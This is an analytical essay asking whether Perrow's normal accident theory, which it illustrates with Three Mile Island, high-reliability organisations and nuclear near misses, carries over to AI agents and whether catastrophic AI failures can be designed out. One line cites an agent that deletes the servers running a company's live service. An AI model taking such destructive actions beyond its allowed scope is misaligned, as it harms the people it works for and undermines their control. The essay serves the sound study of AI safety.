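# Normal accidents theory and AI: do its conclusions hold for AI systems with feedback loops, and can catastrophic failures be designed out?

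## Perrow's theory and the argument that carries it over to AI

Normal accident theory explains why some technologies have serious accidents even when capable people design and run them with care. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979 and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984, second edition 1999). He traced such accidents more to how a system's parts connect than to bad parts or careless staff, and concluded that better engineering could make them rarer but could not rule them out. His cases came mostly from nuclear power, chemical plants, aviation and shipping. Researchers have since applied the theory to artificial intelligence. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, treated AI as a critical technology that may need its own regulation. The practical question is whether engineers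 can design such accidents out.

### Three Mile Island

The Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, had two separate loops of water. The primary loop ran through the core under high pressure and carried heat to a steam generator. There the heat boiled the water in the secondary loop, and the steam drove a turbine. Impurities in the steam would damage the turbine blades, so machines called polishers cleaned the secondary water. In the early hours of 28 March 1979, the reactor was running at 97 per cent power while a crew worked on a clogged pipe at one of the polishers.

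At about four o'clock the pumps that fed the secondary loop stopped. Piccard's *Book Review* (2011), a set of university course notes on Perrow's book, traces this to perhaps a cupful of water that leaked from a polisher's seals and probably set off a false control signal. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* leaves open whether the fault was mechanical or electrical. The plant at first responded correctly, and the turbine shut itself down. Heat now had no way out, so pressure rose in the primary loop, and a relief valve opened on top of the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the loop's pressure steady. Eight seconds in, control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. But the radioactive debris in nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after the reaction ends, at first about 6 per cent of the heat of full operation, and this heat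 must still be removed.

Emergency pumps started to do this but had no effect, because a valve on each of the two emergency lines was shut. Staff had closed both valves for a test two days earlier and had probably forgotten to reopen them. The control panel had a warning light for each valve, but a maintenance tag covered one light and nobody noticed the other, so the pumps ran for eight minutes with the valves shut.

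Meanwhile the relief valve, which should have closed after thirteen seconds, stuck open, and coolant began to pour out of the primary loop. A light on the panel indicated that the valve had closed. The owners had added that light after an earlier failure of the same valve, but Perrow explains in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that they had done it cheaply, so the light showed only whether the valve had received the command to close. A hot drain pipe might have alerted the operators to the leak, but the valve had been leaking slightly for weeks and they were used to the pipe being hot.

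Two minutes into the accident, emergency injection pumps began to push about 1,000 gallons a minute into the primary loop, and the water level in the pressuriser climbed. The operators took this to mean that the loop was nearly full. If it filled completely ("going solid"), it would have no cushion of steam to absorb shocks, and pipes might break. So they cut the injection back to a trickle, as they had been trained to do. But water was boiling in the core, and the steam was forcing water up into the pressuriser. The plant had no gauge for the water level over the core because, the NRC explains, the vessel was always full in normal operation. A hundred alarms went off within minutes, and the computer's printout of events fell an hour and a half behind.

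At 6:22 someone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. In his 2001 encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow credits someone who had just arrived in the control room, though the testimony conflicts. More than a third of the coolant had escaped, and over half the core melted. The NRC estimates that about two million people nearby received an average of 1 millirem of radiation, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and reports no detectable harm to health.

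Perrow counted four failures: the stopped pumps, the closed valves, the stuck valve and the misleading light. Staff could easily have handled any one of them, but the combination caused the accident. Perrow called this "negative synergy" and wrote that "minus two plus minus two can equal minus five thousand". The NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident, listed six potential failures. The President's commission of inquiry judged that the eight minutes without emergency feedwater had confused the operators but had not changed the outcome, and it put most of the blame on them. Perrow replied that their decision became an error only in hindsight, because they had to make it before anyone could know what kind of accident they were in.

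An earlier incident is a difficulty for Perrow's view that the accident was unforeseeable. In September 1977 the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there cut back injection in the same way. The reactor was at 9 per cent power and came to no harm. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, wrote memos urging the company to warn its customers, but the memos were still circulating within the company when the accident at Three Mile Island happened. Perrow pointed out that the NRC received some 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year and that only hindsight shows which one mattered. That is a fair explanation of why the warning got lost, but the sequence was still foreseeable, since several people had foreseen it in writing. The operators on shift had not foreseen it and had no way to see it happening.

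### Two kinds of accident

From this case Perrow drew a general distinction between two kinds of accident, both of which start with something breaking. In a component failure accident, one part fails, or several fail in a sequence that the designers anticipated. A system accident, his other name for a normal accident, involves "the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures", and the operators cannot understand it while it is happening.

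System accidents are by far the rarer kind. US nuclear plants were filing about 3,000 event reports a year. Piccard reports Perrow's estimate that about 10 per cent of these described accidents (damage reaching a whole subsystem or more) and that only 5 to 10 per cent of those accidents were system accidents. That comes to 15 to 30 a year, nearly all of them minor. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," Perrow wrote in *Normal Accidents*. He called these accidents normal because their possibility is inherent in the system, not because they are frequent.

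Perrow applied the label "normal accident" sparingly. He considered Chernobyl, the *Challenger* space shuttle, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and the gas leak at Bhopal in India to be avoidable results of large mistakes. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) added Fukushima to the avoidable accidents because its owner had ignored warnings about tsunamis. He also tightened the definition, so that in a normal accident "everyone tries very hard to play safe" and the system fails anyway. Three Mile Island fits that definition badly, since Perrow had conceded in 2001 that the people running it "did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents". He argued, however, that trying harder would not have prevented an accident there indefinitely.

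### Complexity and coupling

Why do failures join up in some systems and stay separate in others? Perrow's answer uses two variables.

Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned, unfamiliar or invisible ways. It differs from sophistication. Building a fighter aircraft is intricate work, but it proceeds in a visible order, and Perrow calls such interactions linear. His example of complex interactions is the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, a tanker that scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi that was charted in the wrong place. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, where the warmth thinned it and made it flow faster. It then leaked past a shaft seal into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. The cargo affected the engine room because the two were close together, not because a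 designer had linked them.

Closeness of unrelated parts is one of eight signs on Perrow's checklist for complexity. Three others matter most for what happened at Three Mile Island and for the later argument about AI:

- Common-mode connections: one part serves two subsystems, so that its failure disrupts both at once. A heat exchanger is the standard example, and its operators face two sets of symptoms mixed together.
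- Unintended feedback loops. In a feedback loop a system's output returns, directly or through the world, as part of its later input. Many loops are deliberate, as when a chemical plant uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one. The dangerous ones are those that nobody planned or remembers.
- Indirect information, where operators must infer what they cannot observe, as they inferred the water in the core from the level in the pressuriser.

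The other items on the list are interconnected subsystems, few possible substitutions, interacting controls, and a process that people only partly understand. Feedback loops are one of eight items, although Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, paraphrases the whole theory in terms of complexity and "feedback loops". Perrow also insisted that all this is a matter of degree. Linear interactions predominate in every system, and in Piccard's summary the systems most prone to system accidents have perhaps 90 per cent linear interactions, while others have 99.

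Tight coupling is the absence of slack, so that what happens in one part of a system affects another before anyone can step in. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot be delayed, its steps must follow a fixed order, and only one method will reach the goal. There are few spare supplies, equipment or staff, and the only buffers and substitutes are those the designers planned, whereas people can often improvise in a loosely coupled system. Coupling can differ between machines that do the same job. The steam generators in Babcock & Wilcox's design could boil dry in two or three minutes, while in rival designs, Perrow noted, operators had fifteen or thirty minutes.

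He crossed the two variables to make a grid, and placed some two dozen kinds of system on it.

| | Mostly linear interactions | More complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Rail transport, dams | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, research firms |

A university has many unexpected interactions, and values them, but it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision next term. On an assembly line, a breakdown in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. Rail transport and dams have little slack, so failures spread, but staff can usually see what has gone wrong. Only systems in the top right-hand cell have failures that both combine in ways people struggle to understand and spread too fast for them to respond. A system's position can change. Air traffic controllers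 loosened the coupling of their system with separation rules and narrow routes, and the jet engine is more linear than the piston engine it replaced.

### The dilemma and the verdicts

Perrow argued that management cannot simply make up for a system's bad position on the grid, because the two properties call for opposite kinds of organisation. Unexpected interactions between small failures call for decentralised control, because only the people close to the failures have a chance of working out what is happening, and they need the freedom to investigate and depart from the rule book. A fast and unforgiving process calls for central command, because staff have no time to investigate and must carry out a prepared response at once, and only the top of the organisation has a view of the whole. Perrow thought it "difficult, and perhaps impossible" for one organisation to be both, and found that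 those running risky systems usually erred on the side of centralisation.

After Three Mile Island, for example, Babcock & Wilcox issued new instructions telling operators to keep the injection pumps running. Some months later, operators at another plant followed them, with dangerous results, and the instructions were largely reversed. Each rule was right for one accident and wrong for another, and operators had to choose between them before they could tell which accident they were facing.

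Perrow's policy advice follows from two quantities: how much catastrophe a technology could cause, from accidents of either kind, and how much it would cost to do without it. He sorted technologies into three groups:

- Abandon those with great catastrophic potential and cheap alternatives. He put nuclear weapons and nuclear power here.
- Restrict those that are somewhat less dangerous or harder to replace, among them some marine transport and DNA research.
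- Tolerate and improve the rest, such as chemical plants, air traffic control and mining.

By catastrophe, Perrow meant hundreds of deaths at once, or thousands of lives shortened or crippled. System accidents seldom end that way. The release at Bhopal killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, and the US government afterwards counted 17 releases with the same potential at American plants over 20 years. None caused a disaster on that scale, because that also takes the right wind and a crowded neighbourhood that gets no warning. Perrow took some comfort from this and also thought it explained why "elites continue to populate the earth with risky systems". His view of nuclear plants changed over time. In 2001 he allowed that they might in time become highly reliable, but in 2012 he again wanted to abandon existing ones because he thought nobody could break them up into separate modules.

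### From reactors to learned software

By 2001 Perrow had added "software failures" to his list of newly recognised risks. AI researchers still use the theory, although software has changed since then. *EAIR* (2026), a study of risks among AI agents inside companies, counts normal accidents among the older ideas that anticipated its categories.

A learned model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, often billions. Training automatically adjusts those values, over and over, until the function's outputs fit a mass of examples or earn good scores. Nobody writes the resulting rules the way people write the rules of an ordinary program, and a developer who can inspect every value still cannot tell from them how the model will respond to a new input. A language model is a learned model that takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model that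 takes actions through tools over many steps. It receives a task and outputs a command, such as one to run some code or change a file. Ordinary software executes the command, and the result goes back into the model's input, where it affects the next command, so an agent is a feedback loop by design. Companies have also begun to connect agents so that the output of one becomes the input of another, and *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) predicts growing complexity as firms automate more interdependent functions.

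Perrow counted design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment as components of a system. An AI system has all of these, so the model is only one part of it. As an essay on AIhub points out, when an agent deletes the servers that run a company's live service, people have already set its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use.

The argument that carries his theory over to AI is simple in outline. If complex, tightly coupled systems must have system accidents, and AI systems are complex and tightly coupled, then AI systems will have them. If such accidents can be catastrophic, and no affordable redesign changes any of this, then nobody can design catastrophic AI failures out. Laid out as premises, with the question that decides each:

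1. Complex, tightly coupled systems will have system accidents. This is Perrow's own claim. It depends on what "inevitable" means for an event that may be very rare, and on how to explain high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents.

2. AI systems are interactively complex. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) takes this view, on the ground that a larger role for AI components makes a system harder to comprehend. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) extends it to groups of language models, which on its account can fail collectively even if each behaves well alone. The test is how many items on Perrow's checklist really apply to learned models and agents, and whether the feedback loops among them damp errors or amplify them.

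3. AI systems are tightly coupled. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), on autonomous systems and nuclear weapons, observes that automation can tighten the links between components and speed up action to the pace of machines. Here one has to ask how much of the tightness comes with the technology and how much is a choice by those who deploy it.

4. Their accidents can be catastrophic. Dietterich had in mind self-driving cars, surgical robots, critical infrastructure and weapons. The best evidence so far is the run of AI incidents in 2025 and 2026: how much damage they did, how much more they could have done, and whether they were system accidents in the first place.

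5. No design change alters this without giving up most of the benefit. Perrow's reason for thinking so about reactors was that engineers often accept complexity and tight coupling for the sake of efficiency. Canada's CANDU reactors, he noted, were reportedly more forgiving than American ones and far less efficient. For AI the premise has to survive four proposed remedies: backups and second opinions, looser coupling with limits on damage, a person with the power to stop the system, and removal of the hazard itself. Each has its own price, and the premise fails if even one of them works at a price that users would pay.

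## What "inevitable" and "designed out" mean

Perrow's claim that system accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems is hard to judge without knowing what "inevitable" means. The weakest reading is that an accident is certain if the system runs forever. A stronger reading is that an accident is likely within the system's working life, such as the 40 years of a power station. The strongest is that no safety measure lowers the chance at all. A town can reasonably live beside a plant that will have an accident at some point in the next million years, but it has much more to worry about if the accident will probably happen before the plant closes.

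### What Perrow's argument supports

Perrow argues that small failures can always combine in ways nobody anticipated, so every year of operation carries some chance of a system accident. If that chance stays above some fixed level greater than zero, an accident is nearly certain over a long enough time. This is the weakest reading of "inevitable". Without a figure for the yearly chance, nobody can tell whether to expect the accident in 40 years or 40,000.

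Even the weakest reading of "inevitable" fails if the yearly chance of an accident shrinks fast enough. If engineers halve it every year, starting from 1 in 10,000, the total chance over all future time is only about 2 in 10,000, so the accident will probably never happen. Perrow expected the yearly chance to stay above some minimum because nothing people design, build and run is perfect. That is plausible, but it leaves the size of the minimum unknown.

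*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer 2010) argues that some accidents are unavoidable. A reactor's millions of interacting parts allow billions of unexpected interactions, so some billion-to-one coincidence is almost bound to happen. Engineers cannot identify the fatal combination beforehand, even in principle, because the irregularities that make it up look just like the countless harmless ones that every working system tolerates. This makes an accident within a system's working life more plausible, but how plausible depends on how often such interactions occur and how many of them cause harm.

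Perrow's own writing contradicts the strongest reading. In his 2001 encyclopedia entry, he observed that almost all systems that started out complex and tightly coupled had since become more linear or looser, and had avoided disasters that way. He also wrote that pressure to produce greatly increases the opportunities for small failures to interact. Relieving that pressure should therefore make accidents less likely. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a commentary on the book, argues that complexity and coupling are standing conditions, and that some event must still set off the accident. Managers have some control over how often such events occur.

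The strongest reading of "inevitable" still circulates. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research and quality, tells hospitals that under Perrow's theory a major accident becomes more likely over time "regardless of steps taken to increase safety". In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) partly blame Perrow for this reading. They call his conclusion "overly pessimistic" and argue that he considered only one engineering remedy, adding backups, and overlooked ones that simplify a system.

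### From one system to thousands

A short formula links the chance of an accident in one trial to the chance over many. A trial can be a year of operation, a flight or a single task. If each trial has a chance p of an accident, and the trials are independent, then the chance of getting through n of them safely is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one accident is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) derives a program's chance of failing at least once over many inputs from p, its chance of failure on one input. The same calculation works for years of operation. If p is 1 in 10,000 a year, one system that runs for 40 years has a 0.4 per cent chance of an accident. A thousand such systems, running independently for 40 years each, have a 98 per cent chance of at least one accident over their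 combined 40,000 system-years. The owner of a single plant can therefore truthfully call it safe, even though the regulator of the whole industry should expect an accident.

With AI, n can grow very quickly because a developer trains a language model once and then runs many identical copies of it, each handling a stream of tasks. If a model causes a serious accident in one task out of a million, and people give it a million tasks a day, the chance of at least one accident is 63 per cent on any one day and 99.9 per cent over a week.

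These figures assume independence, and copies of one model are not independent. An input that misleads one copy will tend to mislead the others, which makes them prone to common-cause failure (the failure of several supposedly independent parts for one shared reason). The extreme case is a thousand systems that always fail together:

| Over 40 years, with p = 1 in 10,000 a year | Chance of at least one accident | Average number of accidents |
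|---|---|---|
| One system | 0.4% | 0.004 |
| 1,000 independent systems | 98% | 4 |
| 1,000 systems that always fail together | 0.4% | 4 |

The last two rows have the same average number of accidents, but the independent systems have a few spread over the decades, while the linked systems almost certainly have none, with a small chance of a thousand at once. Shared faults reduce the chance of having any accident below what the formula suggests, but they make the worst case far worse. Copies of an AI model fall between these extremes because they share their faults but receive different inputs.

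### Time scales and falsifiability

Knowing that an accident is inevitable is of little use to decision-makers if they don't know when it will happen. Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia (2009) maintained this objection in an exchange with Perrow, in *Reconciliation can lead to better application*. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, they started from the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which each layer of safety is a slice with holes that shift over time. Eventually the holes in all the slices line up and an accident happens, but that may take far longer than anyone intends to run the system, in which case "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes".

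Perrow replied that complexity and coupling do not depend on how long a system has been running, and that normal accidents remain inevitable however reliably an organisation works. He is right about complexity and coupling, and a rare accident can come in the first year as easily as in the fortieth. But his reply does not answer the objection, because whether to build a system depends on the yearly chance of an accident. The number of systems supports Perrow better than his reply does, since an accident too unlikely to matter at one plant can be close to certain across a thousand.

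Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, conclude that it does not appear to be, for two reasons. First, a system may have a normal accident tomorrow however long it has run without one. Second, analysts can define "the system" so that a given event does or does not count as a normal accident. Three Mile Island was a component failure if the system is the relief valve, but an interaction of four failures if the system is the whole plant. Near misses are just as hard to interpret. The political scientist Scott Sagan collected alarming ones from the handling of US nuclear weapons, and Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, observe that his collection could show either how lucky the country had been or how well its defences worked.

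Silvast and Kelman would keep the theory anyway. They argue that even if it is a truism, society does not accept it as one and goes on building technology that will fail catastrophically. Downer's account suggests another defence. If nobody can tell a fatal combination from a harmless one in advance, it is unfair to fault the theory for not predicting the next accident.

I find neither defence as useful as a third, which is that the theory also makes a comparison.

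Systems in the complex, tightly coupled corner of Perrow's grid should have more system accidents, for the same amount of use, than systems elsewhere on it. Data could disprove this. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have placed some systems on the grid partly from a rough idea of their accident rates, which he called a "possible circularity". He wrote that to test the scheme, researchers would have to examine systems he had left out and use more rigorous concepts.

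Leveson and colleagues roughly compare industries' safety records with their positions on Perrow's grid, and think the records count against his theory. In more than 60 years no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident, and airliners crash very rarely, yet Perrow put both in the dangerous corner. Mining, which he placed low on the grid, has always been dangerous. But this comparison counts accidents of every kind, and Perrow held that accidents in mines are mostly component failure accidents. The comparison therefore shows that the grid does not rank industries by overall danger, but not that it fails to predict system accidents. Their other criticism is stronger. Plants within one industry differ in complexity and coupling, so a proper test would classify individual designs.

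Hopkins is harsher in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objecting that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, defines its concepts badly and has little relevance to policy. Perrow would have granted that system accidents are rare, but he answered that their rarity is not very reassuring if they can cause catastrophes.

### Four senses of "designed out"

Engineers who say that they have designed a failure out may mean any of four things:

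- They have made it impossible. A factory that replaces a toxic ingredient with a harmless one may still catch fire, but it cannot poison its neighbours with the old ingredient.
- They have made it rare enough to accept. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this still leaves a chance of about 10 per cent of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They think that reasonable, given how many critical systems each aircraft carries.
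- They have limited the damage it can do. The DuPont company's nineteenth-century gunpowder mills in Delaware had heavy masonry on three sides and a thin wooden wall facing the river. The mills blew up often, and the blast went out over the water and spared the neighbouring buildings.
- They have made it recoverable. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart that they can correct a mistake before two of them collide.

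Perrow's theory rules out only the first of these, and only for system accidents in a system that stays complex and tightly coupled. Three Mile Island shows how much the senses can differ, because its designers failed to prevent a meltdown but limited the harm it did to the public. About 33 hours into the accident, hydrogen from the damaged core exploded inside the containment building. According to *Book Review*, the pressure reached half of what the building was designed to withstand.

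Limiting damage also avoids some of the difficulty that Downer describes. Dulac and colleagues point out that nobody needs to foresee every way a ship might sink to provide lifeboats. But a damage limit is also engineered and can fail. Boeing divided the skin of its 737 airliner into ten-inch panels, with straps around them to stop a tear from spreading, and allowed for tears of up to 40 inches. In 1988 an 18-foot strip of fuselage ripped off Aloha Airlines Flight 243 over Hawaii, and a flight attendant died. Downer calls this an "epistemic accident" because the engineers had good grounds for a belief about the aircraft that turned out to be false.

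### How much testing can show

The most direct evidence that a failure is rare enough is a long run of trials without one. Suppose a system passes n independent trials, all representative of its later use. If its failure rate is p, the chance of passing them all is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, meaning that a system with a higher rate would pass all n trials less than 5 per cent of the time.

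If 300 trials pass without a failure, they support an upper bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate. A bound of one in a million takes three million such trials. If one of n trials fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. At the time of the Three Mile Island accident, the world had fewer than 35 reactor-years of experience with reactors of that size. Even 35 reactor-years without a catastrophic release would not have supported a bound lower than about 9 per cent a year.

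The rule requires a very large number of trials for a widely used system. Showing that the chance of an accident in a year of use is at most 1 per cent takes about 300 years' worth of failure-free trials at the same volume. For the imagined model with a million tasks a day, that is about 110 billion trials.

Butler and Finelli calculated how long this kind of testing would take for flight-control software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour mission. A single test system would run for over a million years on average before its first failure, and 10,000 running in parallel would need 114 years. They then asked whether engineers could save time by fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to under 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If the trend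 continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that removing faults brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Those that remain cause failures less often, so removing them helps less. In tests of one command and control system, total running time rose twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

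Unlike the builders of flight controls, AI developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once and need not wait for real time to pass. Butler and Finelli found that, with such acceleration, a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each would need only 16 days of testing for the same target. Three million short trials of a language model are therefore feasible. But someone must still decide whether each output was right, which can take much longer than producing it.

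The trials must also resemble actual use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that engineers had no way to convert a figure measured in one environment into a figure for another. They also warn that testers can't assume a program that handles two similar inputs correctly will handle one that lies between them. Both warnings apply to AI systems, because users keep finding new tasks for them and operators connect them to new tools. Even if the three million trials represent last year's use very well, they may be a poor guide to this year's.

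Changing the model also weakens the evidence from earlier trials. Even a small repair to an ordinary program can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in the repair except by running the program for a long time afterwards. Retraining a language model can alter many of its internal values at once, so a developer has even less reason to assume that the old results still hold. Strictly, the count of failure-free trials restarts at zero with each new version.

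Some users also look for failures on purpose. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* describes an experiment in which Uesato and colleagues trained a learning agent against disturbances chosen to make it fail, rather than random ones. They found kinds of failure that would otherwise have been extremely unlikely to turn up. The 3/n bound assumes that later inputs come from the same mix as the trials, so it does not apply when a user picks the inputs to cause a failure.

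## High-reliability organisations and control-based safety engineering

If complex, tightly coupled systems must have serious accidents, then organisations that run them for decades without one need explaining. In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying such organisations, and the psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they started with organisations that seemed likely to fail but had not. These were the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power station in California. The team also studied how the station's owner, Pacific Gas & Electric, managed its power grid.

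### Aircraft carriers and the five habits

Aircraft carriers were the most extreme case. Planes take off and land in quick succession on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and live weapons. Many of the crew are about 20, and almost everyone aboard moves on within forty months. For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) followed two carriers, the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*, from training off California to the South China Sea.

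Among other tasks, they watched the crew catch landing aircraft. The aircraft's tailhook snags a cable, and an engine below deck brakes it. Sailors set each of the four engines by hand for the aircraft's weight. Too heavy a setting can pull the hook out, and too light a setting can let the aircraft roll off the deck into the sea. Up to a dozen people around the ship listen in as colleagues repeat the settings aloud. By April 1987 the *Enterprise* had made 250,000 landings, which took about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. By the 3/n rule, that supports an upper bound of three losses per million settings. Experienced crew thought the whole fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years, and the researchers put the rate at about one in a million.

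These impressive figures come from a single task that suits cross-checking unusually well, because the listeners know the right setting in advance and can hear a wrong one.

The researchers were more surprised by how authority worked on the ships. On paper a carrier has a steep chain of command, but during flight operations even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck must halt everything if they see a danger, without asking permission, and faces no penalty for a false alarm. Officers from different units settled most of the next day's flying by arguing among themselves, and appealed to a superior only when they couldn't agree. The carriers therefore seemed to escape Perrow's dilemma by switching between central and local control as the situation required.

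In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed the findings into five habits, which Dietterich summarises:

- Preoccupation with failure: staff study every known failure and near miss, and take a quiet spell as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
- Reluctance to simplify: the organisation employs people with varied training, so that they will interpret the same event differently, and has them review one another's work.
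- Sensitivity to operations: a small group always keeps track of the whole system, and checks whether known inputs explain what it is doing.
- Commitment to resilience: teams rehearse surprises and practise improvising with the procedures they already have.
- Under-specified structures, which later lists call deference to expertise: the person who knows most about a problem decides, whatever their rank.

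Roberts concedes that most of this research picks organisations for their success. It cannot show that the habits caused the success, because organisations that failed may have had the same habits. She also concedes that the team studied only parts of each organisation. The *Enterprise* had a superb record of landing aircraft but still ran aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego. Rochlin and colleagues thought this might be partly because the Navy had combined two difficult exercises into one. They also saw the risks to crew and equipment rise when the Navy cut one carrier's training by just two weeks to save money.

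Leveson and colleagues' more damaging objection is that most of these organisations were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit what passes between them and keep aircraft well apart. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. The staff also knew almost everything about their technology, which changed slowly, and safety rarely conflicted with their other goals. The sailor's right to stop a landing works at sea because stopping there is almost always safe, but a pilot who abandons a landing at a busy airport may fly into the path of an aircraft leaving from a crossing runway.

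This objection does not apply to Diablo Canyon, because Perrow classed nuclear plants as both interactively complex and tightly coupled. But its two reactors have run for a total of only about 80 reactor-years since the mid-1980s. Even with no meltdown in that time, a meltdown rate of nearly 4 per cent per reactor per year cannot be ruled out at 95 per cent confidence, by the 3/n rule.

### Sagan's near misses

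The US nuclear arsenal offered a harder test, because its commanders had backups, strict discipline and strong reasons to learn from mistakes. Sagan used its history to compare the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The optimists held that a well-designed organisation can make up for its members' failings. This is more plausible than "a naive belief" in human rationality, which Sagan denies they had in a passage quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019).

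A review in the *AMMA Journal* (2004) lists Sagan's main cases as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the early-warning organisation NORAD and the crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule, Greenland. Sagan then looked at later events, including a nuclear alert in 1973, for signs that the military had learned from the earlier ones.

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, crews at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California were fitting nuclear warheads to missiles. On 26 October, the base launched a missile without a warhead on a previously scheduled test that leaders in Washington did not know about. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) adds that the Soviet Union, fortunately, had no early-warning satellite in orbit to see the launch. In the same week, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the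 sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned that alarm into the signal to take off. Pilots were already heading down the runway in fighters armed with nuclear missiles when an officer drove out and stopped them.

The 1968 Thule crash showed how a backup can create a danger of its own. Bombers had been circling above the Thule radar so that, if headquarters lost contact with it, a crew could report whether a Soviet attack had destroyed it. One crashed nearby with four nuclear bombs on board. There was no nuclear explosion, but one would have cut off headquarters' contact with both the radar and the bomber, just as an attack would have. According to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, the United States stopped flying armed bombers on alert the next day.

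Sagan concluded that redundancy, discipline and trial-and-error learning had not made the arsenal safe. The near misses can support either theory, but his findings about learning are less ambiguous. He found that incomprehension, political manoeuvring and even cover-ups had limited what the military learned from them. An organisation that hides its near misses lacks the first of the five habits, however many backups it has. Sagan's findings are therefore good reason to doubt that dangerous organisations will keep up the habits, but weaker evidence that the habits don't work.

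### Practical drift

Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational scholar, suggested a way to reconcile the two theories in *Friendly Fire* (2000). The book studies an accident in April 1994, when two US fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board. The sky was clear, and a US radar aircraft was responsible for tracking both pairs.

Planners had written the rules for a tightly coupled operation, in which the fighters would sweep the area before any other aircraft entered. In daily practice the units rarely depended on one another, and each adapted the rules to its own work. Helicopter crews became used to entering before the sweep, and inside the area they used a different identification code and radio frequency from the fighters. These departures did no harm for about three years, until the fighter pilots met two helicopters they did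 not expect. Snook called this slow separation of everyday practice from written procedure "practical drift".

In this account, both theories describe the same organisation at different times. The kind of local judgement that high-reliability researchers admire keeps work running smoothly for years, but it also creates the conditions for a system accident. Leveson and colleagues similarly describe systems migrating towards a state where one small deviation can cause a catastrophe. They add that if one event had not set off the accident, another would have.

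Drift makes a long safe record less reassuring, because the record looks the same whether or not the organisation has drifted. But an inspector can look for drift by comparing what people do with what the rules require. That makes drift easier to act on than the interactions Perrow described, which nobody can foresee.

### Dietterich's lessons for AI

Dietterich applied the high-reliability findings to AI in 2018. He treated an AI system and the people who run it as a single organisation, and drew three lessons.

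The first is that this combined organisation should become highly reliable. The software should monitor its own behaviour, the human team and the surroundings for anomalies and near misses. It should use diverse models, behave in ways that people can predict, and replan as events unfold instead of following a fixed policy. It should also have a model of its own strengths and those of each operator, so that it can send a problem to the right person.

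The second lesson is not to deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot be highly reliable. Dietterich's example is face recognition. Over 15 deployments at public events, police in South Wales found 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, so 91 per cent of the alarms were wrong. He thought a police force could cope with this error rate if staff checked every alarm and kept the list of wanted people up to date. But an officer who wears a camera with the same software and faces someone who might be armed has no time to check, so a false alarm could get someone killed.

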